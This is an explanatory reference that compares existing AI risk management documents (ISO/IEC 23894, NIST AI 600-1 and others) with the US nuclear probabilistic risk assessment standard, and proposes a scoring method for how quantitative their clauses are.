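# Existing AI risk management documents as partial drafts of a quantitative risk standard

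## What a quantitative risk standard contains and how to test a clause against it

A quantitative risk standard sets out what a numerical estimate of risk must contain and how well the analyst must carry out each part. The American nuclear industry has had one since 2002. It specifies the calculations, data and records an engineer needs for each part of an estimate of the chance of a reactor accident. A second engineer can use it to check the first one's work.

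Artificial intelligence has no such document. Companies that build general-purpose AI models (the kind behind chatbots and coding agents) publish accounts of how they assess severe risks, such as help with a biological weapon or a large cyberattack. Four sources partly cover what such a standard would contain: ISO/IEC 23894, an international standard on AI risk management; the generative AI profile from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology; the safety and security chapter of the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice; and independent organisations' ratings of developers' risk management. Anyone who has to draft an AI risk standard, or judge a claim that one already exists, needs to know which parts of it these sources contain. To work that out, it helps to know what a finished standard looks like in the nuclear case and to have a way of reading a clause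 that gives different readers the same result.

### Risk as a set of scenarios

Risk analysts commonly treat risk as a set of scenarios, each with a probability and a consequence:

R = {(s₁, p₁, c₁), (s₂, p₂, c₂), …}

Here s is what goes wrong, p is how likely it is, and c is how bad the result would be. Analysts keep the three apart because multiplying p by c can give the same number for very different risks. A one-in-ten chance of ten deaths and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both come to one expected death, but few people would manage them the same way.

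Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) is used to fill in this list for a complicated installation. The analyst starts from an event that disturbs normal operation and follows the ways in which equipment and people can respond. For each path that ends badly, the analyst multiplies the frequency of the starting event by the probability of each later step. Suppose, with invented figures, that a plant loses grid power once in twenty years, that its emergency generators then fail one time in a hundred, and that the operators fail to restore power in time in one of ten such cases. This path's frequency is 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.1, or 5 in 100,000 per year. Each probability has to be conditional on the earlier steps, because the storm that brought down the power line may also have flooded the generators. The analyst then adds up the frequencies of all the paths.

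The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, sets out what counts as a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) in *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2020), usually known as Regulatory Guide 1.200. A PRA must assess risk quantitatively in terms of scenarios and their frequencies, and it must consist of specific technical elements. The guide also defines two totals for the analyst to calculate. Core damage frequency is the sum of the frequencies of all accidents that uncover and overheat enough of the reactor core to threaten public health off site if the core's contents escaped. Large early release frequency is the sum of the frequencies of accidents that send radioactive material out of the containment before emergency measures can take effect. Core damage frequency is a proxy for later deaths from radiation,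 and large early release frequency is a proxy for early ones, both of which are harder to calculate.

### How the nuclear standard works

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) and the American Nuclear Society (ANS) write the nuclear standard jointly. ASME issued the first version in 2002 for accidents that start inside the plant. ANS added standards for external hazards in 2003 and for fires in 2007, and the two societies merged all three in 2008. The current text is ASME/ANS's *Standard for Level 1/Large Early Release Frequency Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2024). "Level 1" means the part of the analysis that ends at core damage.

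The only hazards the committee explicitly excluded from the scope are deliberate ones, such as sabotage and terrorism. Much of what people fear from AI models is deliberate misuse, so copying the nuclear structure won't help someone drafting an AI standard account for an adversary who looks for the weakest path.

A PRA breaks down into technical elements, the parts that the standard treats separately. For Level 1 the NRC lists seven:

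- initiating event analysis (what can disturb the plant)
- success criteria analysis (what equipment has to achieve to prevent damage)
- accident sequence analysis (the paths)
- systems analysis (how each safety system can fail)
- parameter estimation (the numbers)
- human reliability analysis (operators' errors)
- quantification (the arithmetic)

Interpretation of results and documentation apply throughout the PRA. The NRC does not regard a PRA as complete if any element is missing. A PRA that ignores human error therefore fails without any need to dispute its risk figure, however carefully that figure was calculated.

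Each element has two layers of requirements. A high-level requirement states a general aim, and the supporting requirements under it are single instructions that a reviewer can check one at a time. The index numbers show which supporting requirements belong to which high-level requirement. In the data-analysis element, for instance, the high-level requirement on documentation is HLR-DA-E, and its supporting requirements are DA-E1, DA-E2 and DA-E3. OpenPRA, a software project that maps its data format onto the requirements, lists these on its page *Documentation Demonstrating Regulatory Compliance in the Data Analysis Schema*. Since 2022 an appendix has explained what each action verb in the requirements means, partly for readers whose first language is not English.

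Different uses of a PRA need different levels of rigor, so the older editions state many supporting requirements at three capability categories, from I (coarsest) to III (most detailed). The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, cites the NRC staff's expectation that Category II, which the staff equate with current good practice, will be enough for most applications. In 2022 the committee removed Category III, though analysts may still go beyond Category II. According to ASME/ANS, Category II already involves refined and realistic analysis wherever the risk is significant, and a text meant to identify minimum requirements should not codify more than that.

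Peer reviewers then decide whether a given PRA meets the requirements. The NRC accepts a review procedure written by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. Reviewers record the PRA's strengths and weaknesses as well as its compliance. NRC staff can then skip an in-depth review of the whole PRA and concentrate on the key assumptions and the reviewers' concerns.

Regulatory Guide 1.200 combines the NRC staff's position on what a PRA needs, the consensus standard as one way to satisfy that position, and the peer review. Following the guide is voluntary, but federal regulations give the standard legal weight. They require companies with a combined construction and operating licence to have a PRA that covers whatever the endorsed standards cover, and to upgrade it every four years.

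The guide lags behind the standard. Revision 3, from December 2020, endorses the 2009 edition with exceptions and clarifications, along with a 2017 alternative for earthquakes. According to the American Nuclear Society's *ANS Standards Committee publishes joint ASME/ANS standard* (2024), the 2022 edition was a substantial rewrite with many more supporting requirements, and the 2024 edition made only small changes to it. In March 2025 the NRC's *Risk-Informed Activities Technical Guidance Program* still described endorsement of the 2022 text as a plan for the next revision, and the NRC's *Power Reactors (Division 1)*, updated that August, listed Revision 3 as the latest. Reactors of other designs have a separate guide, which the NRC reissued for trial use in August 2026. The mismatch between editions has little practical effect on a drafter in another field, but it can be confusing, because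 nuclear documents that mention three capability categories and documents that mention two can both be in force.

### A supporting requirement taken apart

One requirement in the data-analysis element, DA-D3 in the 2009 edition, is an example of a numerical instruction. It calls for a mean value and a statistical representation of the uncertainty for the parameters used in the calculation. The action is to provide an estimate, and the object is a parameter, such as the failure rate of a type of pump. The required output is a mean and a range or distribution around it, and a reviewer can check whether the file contains both.

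The word "mean" matters because means can be added even when the quantities are dependent, and for independent quantities the mean of a product is the product of the means. Upper bounds don't combine this way. Multiplying three 95th-percentile values along a path gives a figure well beyond the 95th percentile of the result, and the total over many such paths no longer has a clear meaning. Multiplying means also gives the wrong answer if the same uncertain figure enters a path twice. The result is too low, because the mean of the figure's square is larger than the square of its mean.

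The remaining feature, the grade, is easier to see in IE-A5, a requirement about the search for initiating events. Sandia National Laboratories' *Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA) Standards Comparison Database*, built for the NRC, records the NRC's comments on each clause of the standard, including its preferred wording for IE-A5. In that wording, the analyst must "PERFORM a systematic evaluation of each system" in every category. In Categories I and II, the search goes down to the subsystem or train (one of several parallel chains of equipment that can do the same job) only "where necessary". The stricter Category III removes the analyst's discretion by dropping those two words. It also requires a failure modes and effects analysis, which lists every way a part can fail and what follows, or a comparable systematic process.

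Drafters can learn from the regulator's comments, which show experts testing clauses as part of their job. The staff accepted 30 of the 33 supporting requirements on initiating events without comment. Their objections, in this element and elsewhere, were often to loose wording. They changed "should" to "shall" in a passage on the use of outside experts because "should" sets no minimum. The topics for peer reviewers read like suggestions, so the staff made them a required set. Another passage referred to a "significant" change in the insights drawn from a PRA, and the staff defined this as a change that could alter a decision someone is making with the PRA.

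One comment concerns a number. A note in the standard works out how often an electrical bus fails while the reactor is running:

1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour × 8,760 hours per year × 0.90 = 7.9 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year

The factor 0.90 is the share of the year spent at power. The arithmetic is right, but the staff pointed out that it assumes the hourly failure rate holds for operation at power, and asked for the text to state this. AI evaluators make the same kind of assumption whenever they apply a success rate from a test environment to the real world.

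### The four AI sources

The four AI sources differ in who wrote them, whom they bind and how they word their instructions. ISO/IEC 23894, from the international standards bodies ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission, gives general guidance to any organisation that works with AI. NIST's generative AI profile applies the institute's broader AI risk framework to systems that produce content such as text and images. Independent experts drafted the EU code for the European Commission, and its safety and security chapter covers only the most capable models, which the EU's AI Act classes as having systemic risk. In the ratings, which have no official standing, non-profits such as SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute compare what developers publish, and sometimes what they do, with a list of criteria.

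| Source | Issuer | Date | Addressee | Legal force | Typical verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 23894 | ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission | 2023 | Organisations that develop, provide or use AI systems | None; voluntary guidance | "should" |
| NIST generative AI profile | US National Institute of Standards and Technology | July 2024 | Organisations that design, develop, deploy or use generative AI | None; voluntary | "suggested action", phrased as an imperative |
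| EU code, safety and security chapter | Independent experts, for the European Commission | July 2025 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Voluntary to sign; signatories can use it to show compliance with binding duties in the AI Act | "will" |
| Independent ratings | Non-profit groups, among them SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute | From 2024, with later editions | Developers, and readers who compare them | None; works through publicity | Scoring criterion |

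Unlike the others, a rating criterion does not tell anyone what to do. It still belongs here because a criterion with grades resembles a supporting requirement with capability categories, in that both describe better and worse performance of the same task.

### Eleven elements and a score

Comparing the sources with one another and with the nuclear model requires a common list of topics and a common scale. The list and scale below are specific to this reference, and no standards body has adopted them. The list consists of the nuclear elements, regrouped, without those that only make sense for a reactor, such as the radioactive source term.

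| Element | What a full clause would have the developer produce | Nearest nuclear counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | A list of harms considered, with reasons for leaving any out | Hazard survey and screening; initiating event analysis |
| Scenarios | A step-by-step path from the model to each harm | Accident sequence and success criteria analysis |
| Evidence about the model | Test results tied to particular steps of a scenario | Systems analysis; match between PRA and actual plant |
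| Parameter estimation | A probability or rate for each step, with its data | Parameter estimation |
| Safeguard effectiveness | The probability that each safeguard fails when someone attacks it or relies on it | Systems and human reliability analysis |
| Quantification and aggregation | A figure for each scenario and a total | Quantification |
| Uncertainty | A range for each figure and an account of what the analysis omits | Treatment of parameter, model and completeness uncertainty |
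| Acceptance criteria | A limit, set in advance, against which to compare the result | Guidelines for each application of a PRA |
| Documentation | A record from which an outsider can retrace the figures | Documentation |
| Independent review | A verdict on each requirement from people outside the analysis | Peer review |
| Updating | Dates and events that trigger a new estimate | Configuration control |

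Some of the divisions are debatable. Evidence about the model has its own row because developers find out what a model can do mostly by testing it, whereas engineers know a reactor from its drawings. The case for including acceptance criteria is weaker. In the nuclear system they sit largely outside the PRA standard. NRC guidance on uncertainty describes comparing results with acceptance guidelines for a specified application, so the same PRA can serve decisions with different limits. An AI drafter could likewise put the criteria in a separate document. They stay on the list because a developer needs a limit to decide whether to release a model, and readers will want to know which source, if any, supplies it.

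The row on uncertainty draws on the same NRC guidance, which distinguishes three kinds. Parameter uncertainty is about the value of an input, model uncertainty is about whether the analyst has represented the mechanism correctly, and completeness uncertainty is about scenarios that nobody thought of. An interval around a number covers only parameter uncertainty.

Each clause then receives a coverage score from 0 to 3. The wordings in the right-hand column are invented and all concern uncertainty.

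| Score | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Absent | No clause on the topic |
| 1 | Topic named | "Uncertainty is an important aspect of risk assessment." |
| 2 | Action required | "The developer should describe the main uncertainties in its risk estimate." |
| 3 | Action required with a numerical result or a measurable criterion | "The developer shall report a 90% interval for each probability in its risk estimate." |

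"Required" needs a convention, since three of the four sources are not binding and signing the fourth is optional. Each document is therefore scored as it would apply to someone who has decided to follow it. A "should" or a suggested action can score 2 or 3, because scoring every "should" as a mere mention would duplicate the column on legal force. The verb is recorded next to the number, as in "2 (should)" or "2 (will)", because the NRC staff's objection to "should" still stands.

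A score of 3 is not the right target for every clause. On this scale, DA-D3 scores 3. IE-A5 scores 3 at Category III, where the analyst covers every system down to the train, and 2 at the lower categories, where the words "where necessary" leave the depth open. The nuclear standard would have a mix of scores, and a good AI standard probably would too. Requiring a number makes sense for the probability that a safeguard fails, but very little sense for the description of a scenario. The scores are also ordinal, meaning they can be ranked but not added, so an average over the eleven elements would be meaningless.

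### Scoring a clause

The procedure has five steps.

1. Find the clause. Only operative text counts, so preambles, notes and explanatory annexes stay out unless the operative text makes them binding. The nuclear committee moved most of its notes into non-mandatory appendices for just this reason. Definitions do count, because they can tighten or loosen a word in the clause.
2. Note the verb. "Shall", "will" and "should" introduce actions, as does an imperative in a list of suggested actions. "May" and "can" introduce options, and a clause that offers nothing else scores 1.
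3. Name the output. What would the developer have at the end that an outsider could inspect: a list, a test report, a probability? If the reader cannot name anything, as with "take uncertainty into account", the score is 1 even though the sentence contains a verb.
4. Ask whether two competent reviewers, working separately from the same file, would agree that the developer had met the clause. If they probably would not, the clause cannot score above 2.
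5. Score it for each element it touches. One clause may earn a 2 for documentation and a 1 for uncertainty. An element takes the score of its best clause, with a remark if that clause covers only some of the risks.

The fourth step causes most of the difficulty. It has a precedent in the nuclear industry, where, according to Sandia National Laboratories, peer reviewers need not examine every aspect of a probabilistic risk assessment but must examine enough to reach consensus on each applicable supporting requirement. If careful reviewers keep reaching opposite verdicts on a clause, it has failed as a requirement, even if its content is sensible.

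Qualifiers are the usual cause of disagreement between reviewers. For example, a clause might require a developer to make "an appropriate number" of attempts to break a safeguard. One reviewer thinks 50 attempts are enough and another wants 500. If ten developers made 20, 40, 60, 100, 150, 200, 300, 400, 600 and 1,000 attempts, the first reviewer would pass eight of them and the second would pass two. They would disagree on the six whose numbers fall between 50 and 500. Replacing "an appropriate number" with "at least 200" would remove the disagreement, though both reviewers may object to the figure.

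Reviewers are more likely to disagree when a sentence contains several qualifiers. If two reviewers agree on each of three qualifiers 80% of the time, independently, they agree on all three only about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). Their overall verdicts will match somewhat more often, since both may fail the developer for different reasons, but then the developer gets two different lists of things to fix.

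"State of the art" is harder to check than "appropriate" because reviewers have to settle which methods count, as of what date, and whether the developer needs the best of them or just one of the good ones. The answer also changes over time, so a test that met the requirement in January can fail it in June even if the developer changed nothing.

Qualifiers such as "state of the art" are still useful, because AI changes so quickly that a fixed threshold may be useless within a year, while "state of the art" would still apply. A standard that bans every qualifier will give precise requirements for outdated methods. The nuclear standard keeps many qualifiers. One requirement, for example, has analysts compare their initiating-event results with generic data sources as a "reasonable check". But the standard also has ways to narrow what its qualifiers mean. The NRC staff defined "significant"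 and added the name of one acceptable source to the requirement about generic data. ASME/ANS moved references out of the requirements and into notes, where each is one way to comply, and the committee publishes answers to written questions about what a requirement means. "State of the art" could score 3 if it came with a dated list of acceptable methods that a committee revises.

### Practice on an invented clause

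Consider this sentence, which comes from no real document:

"Before release, developers should carry out appropriate, state-of-the-art testing of their safeguards and take account of the likelihood that users will bypass them."

Most developers could sign the clause without changing anything they do. It uses "should" twice. The first half calls for a record of tests, but two reviewers could easily differ on "appropriate" and "state-of-the-art", so safeguard effectiveness scores 2 (should). The second half mentions a likelihood but doesn't ask anyone to state it. A developer could comply by discussing the matter in a meeting, so parameter estimation scores 1. Acceptance criteria score 0 because the clause sets a deadline for the work but no limit on the result.

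A stricter version might read, "Before release, the developer shall report, for each safeguard on which its risk estimate relies, the mean probability that a tester bypasses it in one attempt, with a 95% interval, from at least 200 attempts on the release version." If testers succeed in 6 of 200 attempts, the estimate is 3%, with an interval of about 1.4% to 6.4% by Wilson's formula for proportions. Any two reviewers could agree on whether the file contains these figures. The clause scores 3 (shall) on safeguard effectiveness and parameter estimation, and 3 on uncertainty for this one kind of parameter. It still scores 0 on acceptance criteria because it gives no way to decide whether 3% is tolerable.

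The improved clause has a weakness that its score does not reflect. If an attacker in the scenario tries 50 times, and each try independently has the measured 3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78%. Across the interval around the measured rate, that chance ranges from about 50% to 96%. A developer who enters 3% into the risk estimate for that scenario has complied with the clause but understated the risk by a factor of about 26. Independence is also a guess, because attackers may learn from failed attempts, which would raise the figure, or run out of ideas, which would lower it. The clause would need to require the developer to state the conditions under which the measured rate holds and how it carries over to the scenario. Peer reviewers would judge whether that statement is convincing.

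## ISO/IEC 23894: a process for managing AI risk without numerical requirements

ISO/IEC 23894, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2023), is the broadest of the four sources. It applies to a hospital buying a scheduling tool as much as to a developer of large models. SC 42, the joint ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, wrote it as a companion to ISO 31000:2018, ISO's general guideline on risk management.

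The clause numbers match those of ISO 31000, so readers can compare the two documents clause by clause. Clause 4 covers principles, clause 5 covers how an organisation sets itself up to manage risk, and clause 6 covers the process itself. Much of the text only refers the reader to ISO 31000. Clause 5 has twelve passages of guidance, and eight of them are a single sentence stating that the matching guidance in ISO 31000 applies. Table 1 covers the eight principles of ISO 31000, and for three of them the AI column reads "No specific guidance beyond ISO 31000:2018".

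### Recommendations that any organisation can adapt

ISO reserves "shall" for requirements and uses "should" for recommendations and "can" for possibilities. ISO/IEC 23894 uses "should" and "can", so an organisation can depart from any part of its guidance without breaching a requirement. Auditors certify organisations' handling of AI against a different document, ISO/IEC 42001, which sets requirements for AI management systems. ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025) describes the rules for those auditors.

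The scope adds that the application of the guidance "can be customized to any organization and its context". If two developers followed it for similar models, one could rate the risk of a cyberattack as "medium" on a three-level scale, while the other could estimate it at 2% a year with an uncertainty range. Both would have followed the guidance, but nobody could tell from their results which model is more dangerous. Table 1 repeats the ISO 31000 principle that a structured approach contributes to "consistent and comparable results", but this is one of the three principles for which the table adds no guidance specific to AI.

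Leaving out numerical requirements is reasonable for a document with such a wide audience, since a single numerical rule would hardly suit both a hospital and a developer. But a drafter who wants comparable risk estimates will need something else to make them comparable.

### Clause 6, step by step

The full ISO/IEC edition costs €149 in Ireland's standards shop. The free sample of the identical European edition, CEN-CENELEC's *Information technology* (2024), ends at the start of 6.3.3, and only the contents list is public from 6.3.4 onwards. The scores below for those later steps are minimums because they are based only on headings, which can justify a coverage score of 1 at most.

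Clause 6.1 recommends that organisations take a risk-based approach to "the AI risks to which they are exposed" and treat those risks "according to the level of risk". It also recommends that they pay particular attention to individual AI projects, because some AI technology is complex, opaque and unpredictable, and that they pass lessons from projects up to the strategic level. These recommendations do not require any document that a reviewer could name, so they score 1. Clause 6.2 is a reminder that AI may affect more people than the organisation first expects, including other parts of society. This is useful for estimating consequences, but it also scores 1.

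Clause 6.3 covers scope, context and criteria. The most checkable sentence in the public text is in its general part, 6.3.1, under which organisations should identify where they develop or use AI, document the result as an inventory, and include it in their risk management process. Two reviewers would probably agree on whether an inventory exists, but they might disagree on whether it is complete because the clause doesn't define what counts as one system. Documentation therefore gets a 2 (should). The inventory lists systems rather than harms, so even a perfect one may not identify any way people could be hurt.

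Under clause 6.3.2, the scope should take account of responsibilities at different levels of the organisation and the purpose of its AI systems. The risk criteria in 6.3.4 are the nearest thing in the document to acceptance criteria. Clause 5.1 makes the governing body responsible for the organisation's overall risk appetite and leaves management to identify, assess and treat the risks. The organisation that creates a risk therefore also decides how much of it is acceptable, which is normal for commercial risk but much harder to defend when people outside the organisation bear the consequences.

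Risk assessment (6.4) has the same three stages as in ISO 31000. Identification (6.4.2) covers assets, risk sources, events, controls and consequences in about three pages. Analysis (6.4.3) covers how to assess consequences and likelihood in about one page. Evaluation (6.4.4) compares the results with the criteria. These topics include everything needed for the set of scenarios, probabilities and consequences. But to turn the five lists from identification into scenarios, an analyst still has to connect a particular source to a particular event, work out which control might stop it, and estimate the chance that the control fails.

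Risk treatment (6.5) covers choosing options and planning how to carry them out. The clause ends with monitoring and review (6.6) and recording and reporting (6.7).

| Step | Clause | Basis | Element it touches | Coverage score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General approach, communication | 6.1, 6.2 | Wording | Risk identification | 1 (should) |
| Inventory of AI systems | 6.3.1 | Wording | Documentation | 2 (should) |
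| Scope | 6.3.2 | Wording | Risk identification | 1 (should) |
| Risk criteria | 6.3.4 | Heading | Acceptance criteria | At least 1 |
| Identification | 6.4.2 | Heading | Risk identification, scenarios | At least 1 |
| Analysis | 6.4.3 | Heading | Parameter estimation, quantification | At least 1 |
| Evaluation | 6.4.4 | Heading | Acceptance criteria | At least 1 |
| Treatment | 6.5 | Heading | Safeguard effectiveness | At least 1 |
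| Monitoring and review | 6.6 | Heading | Updating | At least 1 |
| Recording and reporting | 6.7 | Heading | Documentation | At least 1 |

If the later clauses follow the style of the earlier ones, several of these minimums are actually 2s. A 3 is unlikely, because a numerical requirement would be out of place in guidance that every organisation may adapt. Anyone relying on the rows for 6.3.4 and 6.4.3 should buy the text and check them. No heading in the contents list concerns model evaluations or independent review.

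The three annexes are informative, so this reference's procedure does not score them. Annex A lists common AI-related objectives, Annex B lists risk sources, and Annex C maps the risk management process onto the life cycle of an AI system. Annex B is the most useful to a drafter, as a checklist for risk identification. A supporting requirement could, for example, oblige the developer to go through such a list and justify leaving out any source.

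### Risk as gain or loss for the organisation

According to a note in clause 4, international standards define "risk" in different ways, which often causes confusion. In ISO 31000 and related standards, risk means a deviation from the organisation's objectives, good or bad, so both an unexpectedly popular product and a lawsuit count as risks. Other standards, especially those on safety, count only harm.

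Defining risk as deviation from the developer's objectives, rather than as harm to people, can change a public-safety estimate. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer expects a new model to earn €500 million, and that there is a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would cost the developer €20 billion in compensation. The expected loss is €20 million, so the net deviation from the developer's objectives is a gain of €480 million. This calculation includes harm to the people hurt in the accident only through the compensation, so if they can't sue, it leaves out their harm entirely. A drafter who adopts the process should therefore take the definition of risk from another source, count only harms to people, and exclude the developer's gains from the total.

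A row in Table 2 is relevant to public benefits. It says that when an AI system replaces an existing one, the organisation "can" compare the two, including on safety. If the old system caused five accidents a year and the AI system causes two, the replacement has reduced the risk, but an estimate that reports only the two accidents would not show this. The comparison is optional, so it scores 1, but a quantitative standard could turn it into a requirement to report the risk with and without the model.

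### Little history to learn from

Table 1 also warns that because AI is new and changes constantly, "historical information can be limited" and expectations about the future can change quickly. It says organisations should take this into account but doesn't specify how.

If a harmful event happens at a steady rate of 1.5 times a year, there is still a 5% chance (e⁻³) of seeing none in two years. Two years without an event from a new kind of model therefore can't rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, a rate as high as 1.5 a year. To support a rate below 1 in 10,000 per year from experience alone, a developer would need about 30,000 years of operation without an event, all with models similar enough to the one being assessed. Common failures, such as wrong answers in customer service, don't have this problem, but for rare and severe harms the developer has to combine separate estimates for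 each step of a scenario, as nuclear analysts do, with evidence for each one.

The same row of the table makes the more practical recommendation that developers record, in their risk management process, any contractual or intellectual property restrictions that prevent them from following how customers use their systems. A reviewer can check for this record, so uncertainty scores a 2 (should), although the record covers only one of the many things an analysis may leave out. ISO/IEC 23894 recommends updating the record "when business conditions warrant revisiting", but a safety standard would need a trigger based on the model or its use, such as a new capability or a large new group of users.

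### Reaching numbers through IEC 31010

An organisation that wants to quantify risk can find methods in IEC 31010, a catalogue of risk assessment techniques that accompanies ISO 31000. It includes event trees, fault trees and Bayesian methods, which cover much of what a probabilistic risk assessment does.

Take a hospital that uses an AI system to sort 20,000 referral letters a year by urgency. All the figures here are invented. About 2% of the letters, or 400, are urgent. An event tree follows what happens to them:

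1. The system files 3% of the urgent letters as routine, which makes 12 a year.
2. A nurse who checks the routine pile misses 25% of these, which leaves 3.
3. The delay seriously harms one patient in ten, which gives 0.3 cases a year, or about one every three years.

A fault tree works in the opposite direction, from a failure back to its causes. Here, the nurse skips the check 10% of the time, and when she does check, she misses the letter one time in six, which gives the 25% (0.10 + 0.90 × 1/6 = 0.25). The tree also shows that this figure assumes she skips checks as often as she did during the trial, but she may skip more once she has learned to trust the system.

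Bayesian methods update the figures as evidence comes in. Suppose the hospital gives the 3% estimate the same weight as data from 100 earlier letters with 3 errors. It then audits 200 urgent letters and finds that the system misfiled 12. The new estimate is (3 + 12) / (100 + 200), or 5%, and the expected harm rises from 0.3 to 0.5 cases a year.

The hospital would also have followed ISO/IEC 23894 by writing "likelihood: medium, consequence: high" in a spreadsheet. ISO 31000 lets the organisation choose between qualitative and quantitative analysis, and IEC 31010 includes many techniques without numbers, such as brainstorming and checklists. ISO/IEC 23894 also doesn't list IEC 31010 as a normative reference. It lists only ISO 31000 and two vocabularies, one for risk management and one for AI. A drafter could fix this with fairly little work by naming the acceptable techniques for each element,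 but would still have to write the requirements on how well to apply them.

### Europe's second standard

CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, approved the text unchanged as EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024 in February 2024, so its provisions are still recommendations, worded with "should". The two bodies' members in 34 countries had until August of that year to make it a national standard and withdraw any conflicting ones.

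The European Commission has nevertheless asked CEN and CENELEC for a set of standards to support the AI Act, including a separate one on risk management. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), from the European trade union confederation, identifies the request as C(2025) 3871 and the risk management draft as prEN 18228. ISO/IEC 23894 was unsuitable largely because of its scope, which covers risks to organisations. The draft, previewed on iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, applies to risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and its scope excludes "managing risk faced by organizations". The legal purpose differs too. A product that conforms to a standard cited in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements, and ISO/IEC 23894 is a poor basis for that presumption because nobody can fail its recommendations.

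The draft is much closer to a safety standard. It defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which excludes possible benefits. Its contents list includes clauses on risk scenarios, risk estimation, test plans and the overall risk that remains after all controls, and one annex relates the draft to ISO 31000. It also narrows "state of the art", a phrase that causes trouble for reviewers, to what is "currently and generally accepted as good practice", with a note that this need not include research that is still experimental.

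The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk but sets no acceptable level. A note to its definition of severity states that the definition does not imply a numerical measure. The draft would score 2 on acceptance criteria because providers must set a limit but may choose almost any limit they can justify.

Work on the draft began in April 2024, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), the project record of the German standards body DIN. The public enquiry opened in May 2026, and DIN is accepting comments on the German version until 11 November 2026. iTeh Standards gives 30 March 2027 as the planned publication date. The text can change until then, so a drafter should cite it only as a draft.

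### Revisions and a draft on generative AI

The 2023 edition of ISO/IEC 23894 is still current. India's identical adoption, recorded in BIS's *Information Technology* (2023), has no amendments. The SC 42 business plan of September 2025 doesn't list a revision among its new areas of work. One of the subcommittee's working groups plans to assess possible revisions of existing documents over the next three years, but the business plan doesn't name the documents.

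The new areas include "addressing risks in genAI", and a text that appears to belong to that project is on the website of the Bureau of Indian Standards. ISO's *Information technology — Artificial Intelligence — Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* is an early draft. It cites ISO/IEC 23894 but does not revise it. Its number, date and committee are blank, and a warning on the cover forbids calling it an International Standard. No one can comply with it, but it can show what some of the experts are considering.

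The draft goes further than ISO/IEC 23894 on severe harm. One of its eight objectives is that knowledge generated by AI should pose no catastrophic threat, and the examples given include easier access to information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The contents list has a consequences heading and a likelihood heading for each objective, but all sixteen fall on two pages, which leaves room for little more than placeholders. The introduction says the draft will give "specific factors to consider in likelihood assessment where applicable", so even for catastrophic threats users would get a list of factors and would not have to state a probability.

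Its wording is also weak. Under the catastrophic objective, the text reads "Generated knowledge shall fully consider its influence on societal safety and stability". This scores 1 despite the "shall", because knowledge can't consider anything and the sentence doesn't assign the task to the developer or anyone else. A usable version would name the developer, the harm and the figure to report.

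## The NIST generative AI profile: a catalogue of measurement actions

NIST's generative AI profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), also known as NIST AI 600-1, covers measurement in far more detail than ISO/IEC 23894. A developer can complete a few of its actions only by producing a number. The profile builds on NIST's similarly titled *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), and both documents are voluntary.

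### Four functions, twelve risks and 212 actions

The framework divides risk management into four functions. Govern covers policies and responsibilities, Map covers a system's context and possible impacts, Measure covers testing, and Manage covers the response to risks. Each function has categories and subcategories. A subcategory is a sentence describing a desired state, for example that the organisation has documented how likely each impact is.

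In the profile, NIST reprints each subcategory it covers and lists suggested actions for achieving it with generative AI. Each action has an identifier, such as MP-5.1-002 for the second action under MAP 5.1. The nuclear standard uses similar identifiers to link supporting requirements to high-level ones.

NIST also tags each action with one or more of twelve risks:

- information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons
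- confabulation (confident false output)
- dangerous, violent or hateful content
- data privacy
- environmental impacts
- harmful bias or homogenization
- human-AI configuration (for example, over-reliance on a system)
- information integrity
- information security
- intellectual property
- obscene, degrading or abusive content
- value chain and component integration

The profile contains 212 actions: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. They cover 49 of the framework's 72 subcategories. NIST explains that its public working group concentrated on governance, content provenance (tracing where a piece of content came from), pre-deployment testing and incident disclosure. The 23 subcategories without actions include MAP 1.5, on setting risk tolerances, and MANAGE 1.1, on whether development or deployment should go ahead. For these 23, developers still have the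 framework's general guidance but no steps specific to generative AI.

NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. This definition suits a safety standard better than the ISO 31000 definition, under which a profit can offset a harm. A drafter should still require probability and magnitude to be stated separately.

### Likelihood and magnitude: MAP 5.1

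MAP 5.1 is the closest thing in the profile to a requirement for parameter estimation. It describes an organisation that has identified and documented the "likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact", using past uses of similar systems, incident reports, outside feedback or other data. A reviewer could check whether each impact has a likelihood and a magnitude. But "low" would be a valid entry for likelihood, so MAP 5.1 gets a coverage score of 2.

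The six actions under MAP 5.1 are narrower than the statement itself. MP-5.1-002 suggests that developers rank risks by likelihood and potential impact, but only for harms related to content provenance, such as deepfakes. MP-5.1-006 calls for estimating the likelihood of known and potential vulnerabilities. Neither specifies a unit or a time period, and none of the six calls for estimating the probability that someone uses a model to build a weapon.

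Ranking also needs a rule for combining likelihood with impact, and NIST doesn't supply one. In an invented example, harm A has a 30% chance of happening in a year and would affect 10 people, harm B has a 5% chance and would affect 100, and harm C has a 0.1% chance and would affect 1,000. The order is A, B, C by likelihood, C, B, A by impact, and B, A, C by expected number of people affected (5 for B, 3 for A and 1 for C), and all three orders would satisfy MP-5.1-002.

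### Risks that nobody can measure: MEASURE 1.1

Under MEASURE 1.1, an organisation selects metrics for its most significant risks first and documents the risks it will not or cannot measure. Five of the nine actions listed there deal at least partly with content provenance. MS-1.1-005 mentions CBRN and offensive cyber capabilities, but it only suggests evaluating new ways to measure them, so the developer still chooses the metric.

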